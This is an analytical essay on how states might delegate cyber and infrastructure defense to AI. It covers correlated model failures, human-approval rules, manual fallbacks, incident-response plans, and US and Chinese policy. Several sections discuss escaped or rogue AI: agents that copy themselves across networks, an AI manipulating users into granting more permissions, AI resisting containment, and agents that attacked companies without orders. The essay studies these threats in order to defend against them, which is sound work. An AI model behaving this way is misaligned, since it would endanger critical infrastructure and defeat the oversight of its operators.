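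Suppose a power company has three defenses, and an attacker has to get past all of them. One detects suspicious logins, one checks commands to substations, and one monitors data leaving the network. Each misses 5% of attacks. If the failures are independent, all three miss 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125% of attacks, or one in 8,000. If they run on the same AI model and miss the same attacks, they could all miss up to 5%, or one in 20. This common-mode failure would make a complete breach up to 400 times as likely.

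Even a small overlap in the defenses' flaws makes it much more likely that all three fail at once. If each defense fails 5% of the time, and one in ten of those failures comes from a flaw that all three share, they fail together in about 0.5% of cases, roughly 40 times as often as independent defenses would.

Ordinary defensive software can fail this way too. In 2024, without any attacker involved, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's cybersecurity software crashed Windows computers around the world and left them unable to restart, so people had to repair them by hand. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites estimates that the outage cost US firms more than $5 billion and the world about $13 billion.

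An obvious precaution is to buy AI from several companies. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested how well this works when AI writes a defense program. It repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people each independently wrote a program that uses radar data to decide whether to authorize a missile launch. The human programmers had made many of the same mistakes as one another.

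For the new experiment, Ron and colleagues used 23 AI models, five coding tools and three programming languages. They got 48 programs that passed a screening test, and ran each on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs had failed independently. Many programs made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. Programs from different tools, or in different languages, often failed on the same inputs.

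Diversity still helped. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in groups of three and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million, and the worst result fell from 10,469 to 419. The groups that failed 419 times probably contained at least two programs with the same mistake, which a vote can't correct. The threefold improvement in the average is worthwhile, but a planner who assumed the programs failed independently would expect far more.

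Other studies have found similar overlap. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five programs gave less than half the improvement it would have given if their errors had been independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors matched perfectly. The models may have seen some of the answers in training, and forecasting isn't the same as spotting intruders, but this is a lot of overlap for products from three competitors. The paper suggests that the models learned from much of the same public text and that their developers trained them in similar ways.

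Better models may make the problem worse. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites research in which models' errors became more correlated as the models became more capable. Suppose an upgrade cuts each defense's failure rate from 5% to 2% but raises the share of failures caused by a flaw common to all three from 10% to 50%. The chance that all three fail together would then double from about 0.5% to 1%.

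*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that how much excess agreement researchers find between models depends on how much they would expect if the models were independent. For example, models will often fail together on questions that are hard for all of them, even if they have nothing else in common. An attacker can exploit a shared failure whatever its cause, but a defender needs to know the cause, because buying a different model won't help against an attack that is hard for every model to stop.

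Choosing models that fail differently is also difficult. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines whether models are more alike when they share a developer or architecture or are similar in size. But *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) calls such labels weak evidence of independence, and recommends measuring how the models behave and checking the results against real failures. A power company would have to run the same simulated attacks against all three defenses and count how often the defenses missed the same attacks.

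The overlap is likely to be greatest if one model does everything. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that a model that tends to overlook a certain flaw will miss it whether it is writing, defending or testing software. A government that used one model to write patches, guard the grid and run the exercises could get excellent results in every exercise and still be vulnerable to an attack the model missed. A circuit breaker that an engineer can open by hand doesn't have this weakness, which is another reason to combine AI with measures that don't depend on it.

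### The danger of refusing automation

A state that keeps people in charge may be helpless against a rival that doesn't. US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told commanders in a memo to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*). The memo sets out the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026) and gives every military department and combatant command 30 days to name at least three projects that will quickly follow the department's leading AI projects. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the strategy measures success by how fast the military adopts technology, not by whether it is reliable.

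Hegseth could be right to put speed first for some systems and wrong for others. Imperfect alignment matters little in software that forecasts fuel demand for a human planner, but much more in a system that can disconnect any machine on a military network. A general rule that speed comes first will be too reckless for systems of the second kind.

There is a good case for standing authority where people are too slow to help at all. Suppose attacks move so fast that advisory AI gives no protection. Expected losses with advisory AI are then 10 from the rival and 1 from loss of control, for a total of 11. The total is 7.6 for measures without AI and only 6.5 for standing authority. The government should then delegate, but only the decisions that need such speed. These may include isolating an infected server, but they do not include choosing which base gets ammunition next week.

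The same worry applies to an AI that has escaped someone else's control. *Option control* discusses an extreme version of this worry, the hypothesis that only another superintelligent AI agent could stop a superintelligent one from gaining a decisive advantage. If that is true, a country that relied on separated networks and trained crews would have no real defense against such a system.

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose the opposite hypothesis, that even a superintelligence would face limits from physics, information theory and the difficulty of some computations. In their example, Alice and Bob exchange messages that an AI called AIvan wants to read. As AIvan becomes more capable, they take their encryption keys offline, shield their equipment so that it doesn't leak signals, and finally switch to a one-time pad, a truly random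 key that no amount of computing can break. AIvan might still persuade someone to hand over the key, but this gets harder if several people have to agree. Vermeer and Heitzenrater claim that such a defense could slow the AI down and make it easier to detect, but not that it would be perfect.

A commentary on their work, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, argues that human attackers have already beaten many of these safeguards. Stuxnet, for example, got into a network that had no outside connection. The commentary also warns that protecting all the equipment an AI could turn against people might take years, which would be too long if AI improves quickly. But it supports the general approach because the same defenses would work against hostile states as well as misaligned AI.

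Neither side has tested its arguments, because there is no superintelligence to test them on. The commentary is right that existing safeguards wouldn't keep one out indefinitely. But even a delay could help a country by giving operators time to disconnect more systems and switch to manual control.

Even if only an AI could stop an escaped AI, a country would still need one that it could trust. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers specialized AI alongside two other extreme responses, shutting down the global internet and setting off an electromagnetic pulse high above the Earth. An AI that hunted another across the world's networks would need access to those networks, so if it was misaligned too, the world would have two escaped systems to deal with. The fear of being helpless against an escaped AI is therefore a strong reason to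 develop reliable defensive AI early, but it does little to justify giving authority to an unreliable system.

### Whether one state's restraint achieves anything

Keeping people in charge of national defense may look pointless if other countries automate theirs. An AI that escapes in one country can do harm in all of them, so a government that holds back could suffer the damage anyway and also have a slower defense.

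Suppose AI systems in other countries add 2 to this country's expected loss, whatever it does. In the original example, the total rises from 6 to 8 for advisory AI and from 6.5 to 8.5 for standing authority. Advisory AI is still better by 0.5 because the danger from abroad is the same either way, as in the game between two states.

The objection would be much stronger if a catastrophe from abroad were almost certain. If foreign AI had a 90% chance of destroying the country, a domestic system with an independent 10% chance of doing so would raise the total risk by only one percentage point, compared with almost ten points if the foreign risk were 1%. The objection is also weaker for failures that mostly affect the country itself, such as a grid AI that locks out its own operators.

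Danger from AI built abroad also makes measures that don't use AI more valuable, because a manual fallback helps against an escaped AI no matter who built it. Jackson thinks a country could gain a real advantage by protecting itself against its competitors' AI accidents. It could do this without their agreement, and even without knowing which of them had caused an accident.

### Jackson's case that safety helps a country compete

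Jackson challenges the comparison differently, by rejecting the zero-sum assumption that a country has to slow down its AI to make itself safer. He starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and whose failures spread too fast for people to correct. Extra safety devices don't solve this and can create new unforeseen interactions. Jackson expects AI agents to cause such accidents regularly, because organizations are adding these agents to power grids, supply chains and other already complex systems.

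In that world, Jackson argues, building the most advanced AI first would be like winning a sprint at the start of a marathon. Countries would then spend years collecting the benefits of AI, minus the damage it did. A country that finished second in the sprint could win the marathon by managing that damage better. Jackson illustrates this with a runner-up that suffers just 5% less damage than the country that finished first.

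Invented figures illustrate how this could happen. Suppose AI gives each country benefits of 100 a year. The winner has costs of 90, so it gains 10 a year. The runner-up starts five years later with costs 5% lower, at 85.5, so it gains 14.5 a year, and its total gains overtake the winner's about 16 years after the winner started. If the winner's costs were 102, it would lose 2 a year, while the runner-up, with costs still 5% lower, would gain 3.1.

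But the effect depends on costs being nearly as large as benefits. If the winner's costs were only 10, a runner-up with costs of 9.5 would need about 900 years to catch up. Jackson recognizes that resilience matters less when accidents do little damage. His argument therefore relies partly on accidents being very damaging, and he presents resilience as a hedge for countries that can't tell whether they will be.

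He also says that the national AI strategies of the United States and China include measures to manage risk but don't treat them as a source of national advantage. He thinks these measures could help a country in the race for advanced AI, economic adoption, global markets and military power, and could also help avoid a race to the bottom on safety. For example, foreign customers might prefer AI from a country they trust to use it responsibly.

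Jackson is right that the tradeoff between the two dangers isn't fixed. The loss of 3 that standing authority adds in the table depends on how a government deploys the AI, including what the AI can access and whether people can still take over. If careful deployment cut that loss to 1.5 without weakening the defense, standing authority's total would be 5, which is better than advisory AI's even at the original level of threat. Many of his measures change how people use AI rather than how developers build it, so a country could adopt them without slowing its research.

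Jackson's argument is less convincing for the defenses that cause the most concern. Perrow's theory suggests leaving slack in a system so that people have time to notice an error before it spreads. Jackson concedes that some of the most valuable uses of AI instead need fast responses and closely linked systems. One example is an AI that has only minutes to stop an intruder and can't wait for human approval.

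Jackson deliberately leaves out extreme scenarios, including human extinction. That is reasonable for a paper about recovering from accidents, but a country can make up for an expensive accident only if it survives as a functioning state. The advantage he describes also takes 16 years to appear, so a government that expects a war next year may care little about it, even if it accepts every step of his argument.

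Private companies may also hesitate to pay for protection, because a failure at a less careful company could still reach them. Jackson describes this as a weakest-link problem. For example, a port that spends millions on manual fallbacks will still have ships waiting if the railway that serves it loses its AI and can't run without it. He suggests that businesses agree to invest together, or that governments take the lead.

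## Limits on delegation and whether they hold under pressure

A government that delegates part of its defense to AI systems can restrict what those systems can access, reserve some decisions for people, keep equipment and staff that work without AI, plan for emergencies, and agree on rules with rivals. Each limit addresses only some failures, and some limits create weaknesses a rival could exploit. A limit also has to hold in a crisis, when ministers will most want to drop it, so it matters how long dropping it would take. Removing the safety valves from a country's water mains would take much longer than widening an AI's permissions, which an administrator can do in a minute.

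### Access and permissions

Stix and colleagues focus on how people deploy an AI, because researchers don't yet understand well how capabilities and propensities contribute to loss of control. They recommend that a government first ask whether the setting is high-stakes, as military networks and critical infrastructure are, and whether a failure there could spread to other systems. The government should then give the AI only the access its task requires, after considering what else the AI could do with that access. Under the principle of least privilege, the AI's permissions should also be the minimum the task requires.

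Suppose a power company with 4,000 machines lets its AI isolate up to 20 an hour without approval. A faulty AI could cut off at most 160 machines in an eight-hour night, whether the cause was misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. The cap wouldn't slow the response to small attacks, but it would greatly weaken the response to the largest ones. If an attacker infected 100 machines in ten minutes, 80 of them would have to wait for a person to approve their isolation.

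A supervisor facing those 80 machines would raise the cap, and would probably be right to. The greater danger is that nobody lowers it afterwards. The company could make any wider authority expire after 12 hours unless a named manager renews it, so that the limit returns even if everyone forgets.

Stix and colleagues also warn that a future AI might manipulate poorly informed users into giving it more access or permissions. This would be easiest during an attack, when such a request would look reasonable. They conclude that a society that depends on such systems would have to contain the danger permanently through testing, monitoring and emergency plans. A utility without enough staff to cover its night shift would struggle to do this.

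### Human approval for severe acts

A government can let an AI handle routine actions alone but require human approval for a short list of severe ones, such as entering foreign computers, disconnecting a control room or firing a weapon. This limit addresses escalation and irreversible errors. It also gives reviewers enough time to check each severe action properly. Two reviewers can't properly check 600 recommendations in a shift, but one could check five severe ones in under an hour.

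The list of actions that need approval has to cover accumulated effects as well as single acts. Otherwise, an AI allowed to isolate one substation without approval could isolate all 400, one after another, without ever needing approval. A better rule would require approval once a certain number of substations, say five, were off the network at the same time.

Requiring human approval puts a country at little disadvantage against a rival when the act doesn't depend on speed, as with most operations on foreign networks. The disadvantage is much greater in missile defense. An attacker could also cut off the people who give approval. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) describe an extreme response to this fear, a "cyber dead hand" that would retaliate automatically if an attack killed a country's leaders or cut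 it off from cyberspace. They think it would appeal particularly to smaller powers that can't afford nuclear weapons. But a country that fears this kind of attack could instead authorize several deputies in different places to order retaliation, since retaliation rarely has to come within minutes.

The US Army's idea of loosening human control as an attack worsens suggests that many rules requiring human approval would not last through a war. Rules about operations abroad might hold better than rules about isolating machines at home, because officers gain less by dropping them.

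### Keeping the worst outcomes out of digital reach

A pump that receives the wrong command can burst a water main, but a spring-loaded relief valve on the main will open at a set pressure whatever the computer does. Steffenson's *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* argues for designing critical infrastructure on this principle. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, the US government laboratory where Steffenson works, have promoted such methods for more than a decade. Operators identify the functions that must not fail, work out how their equipment delivers them, and redesign it so that no digital command can cause the most catastrophic failures. They can do this without disconnecting everything.

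The valve works equally well against a rival's hackers, a misaligned AI and a tired engineer. It doesn't weaken the country's defenses, and a government would have no reason to remove it in a crisis. But it only keeps the pipes from bursting. An AI that controlled the pumps could still turn them all off and leave the city without water.

Operators put off such work because digital connections are cheap and profitable, while the value of resilience is nearly impossible to measure until they need it. Steffenson says redesign is becoming more competitive as the cost of constant cyber defense rises. He gives no figures, however, and the laboratory has a stake in its own methods. The claim is most plausible for a few devices that prevent very expensive damage and least plausible for rebuilding whole networks.

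Physical safeguards also let operators tolerate more suspicion before switching off an AI, because they limit the harm it can do. If safeguards halve the harm that switching it off would prevent (H) from 1,000 to 500, while the harm that switching it off would cause (S) stays at 400, the chance of harmful behavior needed to justify switching it off rises from 40% to 80%. To make the AI easier to remove, operators have to lower S, which requires a manual fallback.

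### Military AI cyber agents and non-digital backups

Dubber and Lazar recommend such fallbacks because another country's military AI cyber agents, which plan and carry out cyber operations on their own, may pose a danger. In their view, AI safety researchers have described loss of control too vaguely, and usually in terms of superintelligence. Military ethicists have concentrated on physical weapons, which, unlike software, stop when they run out of fuel or ammunition.

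They argue first that these agents are feasible. AI tools can already help with almost every stage of an attack, from scouting a network to hiding in it, and a coordinating model could direct them. In their example, a government tells an agent to disrupt an election. The agent breaks into the electoral commission, learns from stolen documents that staff print the voter rolls a week before the vote, and wipes the servers the day before the printing.

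Dubber and Lazar argue that states also have reasons to build such agents and aim them at electricity, fuel and water supplies, because threatening a rival's civilians is a powerful form of coercion. Competition pushes states to field the agents before they have finished testing them. An escaped agent could copy itself around the world, or spread parts of itself over many machines so that surviving parts replaced lost ones, and defenders could never be sure they had found every piece.

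In 2025 Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed such an agent, and considered independent decision-making inside a real network the weakest part of the argument. The incidents of summer 2026 greatly strengthen that part, because agents attacked real companies without orders. The incidents don't support the claim about persistence, since people stopped them once they understood what was happening. Dubber and Lazar concede that a model spread over distant machines would be slow and hard to coordinate, but regard this as an engineering problem.

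Dubber and Lazar dispute that AI is too fragile to survive on real networks. They say that network traffic is easier to interpret than a battlefield because it follows fixed formats, and that two simple worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017. The worms show that crude software can spread widely, but not that an agent could pursue a goal for months. Thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from companies without timely detection, so defenders might miss an agent's large files moving. The agent could also move fewer of them by installing itself fully on a few powerful machines and leaving only tiny programs elsewhere.

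Dubber and Lazar want governments to keep offensive tools from leaking or reaching proxy groups, and to develop detectors and decoys. They also want infrastructure that people can run without computers. Operators would segment their networks, keep manual overrides, store critical records in non-digital form, and prepare manual signals and offline recovery instructions.

Most of this is old advice, as Dubber and Lazar admit. Operators have neglected it because of its cost and complexity, or because they trust their digital defenses too much. These measures don't weaken a country against a rival, and a government would be unlikely to abandon them in a crisis. But a government couldn't introduce them once a crisis had begun, and staff can forget how to use a manual override while it is still in place.

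### A port that works by hand four days a year

Suppose a port uses an AI scheduler to decide which cranes unload which ships and where each container goes. Once a quarter, the port turns the scheduler off for a day and its staff make these decisions themselves.

| Who schedules the work | Containers a day |
| --- | --- |
| AI scheduler | 10,000 |
| Staff who practice every quarter | 6,000 |
| Staff who never practice | 2,000 |

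The port's four practice days a year each delay 4,000 containers, for a total of 16,000, or about 0.4% of its annual traffic. If a fault later forced the port to withdraw the scheduler for ten days, staff who had practiced would fall 40,000 containers behind, compared with 80,000 for staff who hadn't, so practice would prevent 40,000 delays.

If every delay does the same harm, the drills are worthwhile only if the port expects to lose its scheduler more than once every two and a half years. But a delay in an emergency, when ships arrive without warning and some carry ammunition or medicine, might do ten times as much harm as a delay on a planned day. The drills would then be worthwhile if such an emergency happened more than once every 25 years.

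The drills also make it easier to act on suspicion. If a harmful scheduler would delay 200,000 containers, a port should withdraw it for ten days only if the chance that it is acting harmfully is above 40% with unpracticed staff, or 20% with practiced staff.

One drill every three months may not be enough. If a quarter of the workers are off on any given day, each worker practices about three times a year, and a drill on a quiet Sunday does little to prepare them for a busy Monday. The port can check by recording how many containers the staff move during each drill. If the number falls from 6,000 to 4,500 within a year, they need more practice. The drills would also show whether the staff can still reach trucking companies by phone.

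A rival that knew the date of a drill could attack that day, so the port should vary the dates and keep the scheduler ready to restart. In a crisis the port would probably cancel its drills. That would do little harm for a few months, because staff would keep most of their skill, but in a war lasting years the port would have to resume the drills or lose its fallback.

### Emergency plans

Even a well-practiced port needs someone to decide when to withdraw the scheduler. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no agreement among governments and companies on the warning signs. They recommend that developers set and rehearse rules for escalating a problem and prepare containment measures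 in advance, and that governments consider mandatory incident reporting. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises also wanted a plan in place beforehand.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes matching the containment of catastrophic incidents to their severity and treating accidents differently from cases in which an AI deliberately resists control.

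| Class | What the severity justifies | Response to an accident | Response to an AI that resists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Local measures, up to a single facility | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, AI countermeasures |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks | Cutting off networks and computing, with international help |
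| 2 | Widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects |

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic interventions that people set up in advance and can quickly reset. Stock exchanges use them to pause trading when prices fall sharply. Against an AI that resists, officials would take deliberate steps of increasing severity, each requiring higher authorization than the last. They would keep each step in place until they confirmed that the threat was gone, because restoring the network too early could let hidden copies of the AI restart.

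Gruetzemacher wants the AI to be disconnected by default if its circuit breaker fails. In national defense, a rival could exploit that default by tripping the breaker to remove the defense just before an attack. The breaker should therefore switch to a simpler defense, such as a fixed rule that blocks all outside connections. A breaker is fairly likely to work as planned in a crisis because it doesn't need a minister's decision, but officers who fear false alarms may disable it beforehand.

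The scheme is harder to use when officials don't know what kind of incident they face. Gruetzemacher leaves out detection, verification and geopolitics, so the scheme applies only after officials have solved much of the problem. A Class 2 shutdown could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. It would require extremely confident verification, which Gruetzemacher concedes may not be available quickly.

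The more practical part of the proposal is preparation. Leaders are more likely to authorize a shutdown if they know their country can survive it, so reserves of food, medicine and power make containment more credible. These reserves would also help in a war. Gruetzemacher suggests that such resilience might deter an AI from trying to take control, much as denial deters a state, though an AI that expected its developers to replace it soon might take the risk anyway.

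### American rules on autonomous weapons

A state can also restrict in advance what its military may delegate. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The word "appropriate" leaves much room for interpretation. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon system, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points to continuing disagreement about what counts as an autonomous weapon. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, so it doesn't limit an AI that isolates military networks.

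In a June 2026 memorandum known as NSPM-11, President Trump ordered an update of the directive, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The memorandum calls for AI that respects the chain of command, but Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets it as a shift in priority from caution to speed. By early December the Pentagon had apparently not published the update.

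The military's targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April without telling the public, gives a better idea of how such limits might hold up. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that, according to the new text, the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems." The doctrine also says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and requires clear ethical guidelines, but it doesn't provide them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may be true today, but under the doctrine it could change depending on what a rival does.

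Suppliers can set limits too, but those limits are weak if the government can buy from someone else. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out using its models in fully autonomous weapons, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the contract allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, Hegseth sought to label the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Under NSPM-11, agency heads must also end agreements with companies whose "pattern of conduct" conflicts with the administration's policy, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026).

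The Associated Press reported that six technology companies accepted internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee under the White House accord of 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary, and these commitments don't limit how much authority a ministry gives an AI after buying it. Good audits could still reveal that a model is misaligned before a ministry comes to depend on it.

The Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programs under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it is due to start operating by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate his existing authority if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation. People could still decide every strike under such a command, but the command has a firm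 deadline and the new rules on autonomy apparently don't. Senator Mark Kelly has introduced two bills to protect human judgment and skills as the military adopts AI. Congress had not passed them by late November, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026).

### Agreements with China

A government may find it easier to keep a limit if its rival keeps it too. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar see public statements like this as a sign that nuclear powers share a preference for keeping AI away from launch authority. If so, neither side gives up much by keeping the agreement, and it would probably hold in a crisis. But it doesn't cover AI warning systems, which could falsely report to a president that missiles are on their way.

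Trump and Xi discussed a broader limit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions," according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included the agreement. The account from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), was vaguer. It said Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

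Bessent's two descriptions differ a great deal. Requiring people to take part in every military decision would prevent an AI from isolating an infected military server by itself, while a rule covering only major actions would let it isolate thousands. Involvement is also weaker than approval, since an officer who orders a cyber operation and lets an AI choose the targets is involved without approving them. A government could follow the looser rule throughout a crisis while delegating almost everything. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders could come to rely on machines under the pressure of war if there are no clear limits on which decisions belong to people.

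The planned US–China incident channel is meant to reduce the danger that one country mistakes the other's AI accident for an attack. The two governments agreed in September to set it up and to hold a dialogue on AI risks by November, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In early November, Bessent said that each side would be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On 17 November, it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). There seems to be no public account of the November round, apart from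 reports of the presidents' meeting.

If an American defensive AI broke into a Chinese ministry, an early warning from Washington might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered it. But Washington could give that warning only if it knew about the break-in. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to make AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. That threshold would limit trivial alerts, but it could exclude a quiet break-in at a ministry, which might alarm Beijing more.

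A warning reveals a failure, and perhaps a secret capability, so the sender has a reason to stay silent. The sender could also falsely describe a deliberate attack as an accident. The receiver has more reason to believe a warning that arrives before the intrusion has been noticed and includes the technical details needed to stop it. Triolo thinks the warning channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

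### What a rival could verify

A rival can check some limits more easily than it can check software settings. The table compares them, with rough guesses for the times.

| Limit | What a rival could check | How quickly a state could abandon it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow permissions | Almost nothing from outside | Minutes |
| Human approval | Whether some responses are too fast for a person | Minutes |
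| Mechanical safeguards | Whether the device is there and works | Weeks |
| Manual fallback | Whether a port or city can run for a day without AI | Months, as skills fade |
| Incident warnings | Whether warnings arrive for incidents the rival has already detected | Immediately |

A rival can sometimes tell that a defender has broken a promise to have people approve its AI's actions. If a network cuts off an intruder two seconds after the first alarm, no person approved the action. A ten-minute delay doesn't show that someone did, because software can wait too, and the rival still wouldn't know which settings the defender was saving for a war. It is easier to verify that a defender can operate without its AI, but this reveals less about how much it normally delegates. For example, a port that works well by hand in front of foreign observers may give all the decisions back to its AI the next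 morning.

Dubber and Lazar argue that a ban on military AI cyber agents would fail, partly because compliance would be hard to verify. A state couldn't show what its cyber weapons do without revealing the flaws they exploit, which would make the weapons useless. These weapons are also cheap, easy to deny and particularly valuable to weaker states. Their code can leak as well. Hacking tools from the US National Security Agency spread quickly after a group called the Shadow Brokers released them. Dubber and Lazar also fear that a ban would make defenders complacent.

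These are good reasons not to rely on a ban, but they are weaker against a narrower rule against only a cyber dead hand. Automatic retaliation deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, so a state that built a dead hand in secret would lose most of the benefit.

Some limits are worth keeping even if a rival's promises can't be trusted. A government that caps what its grid AI can disconnect, or keeps its dockworkers' skills up, is mainly protecting itself from its own systems, so it benefits however the rival sets up its AI. The value of limits on retaliation and operations abroad depends more on what the rival does, and those limits are also the hardest to verify.
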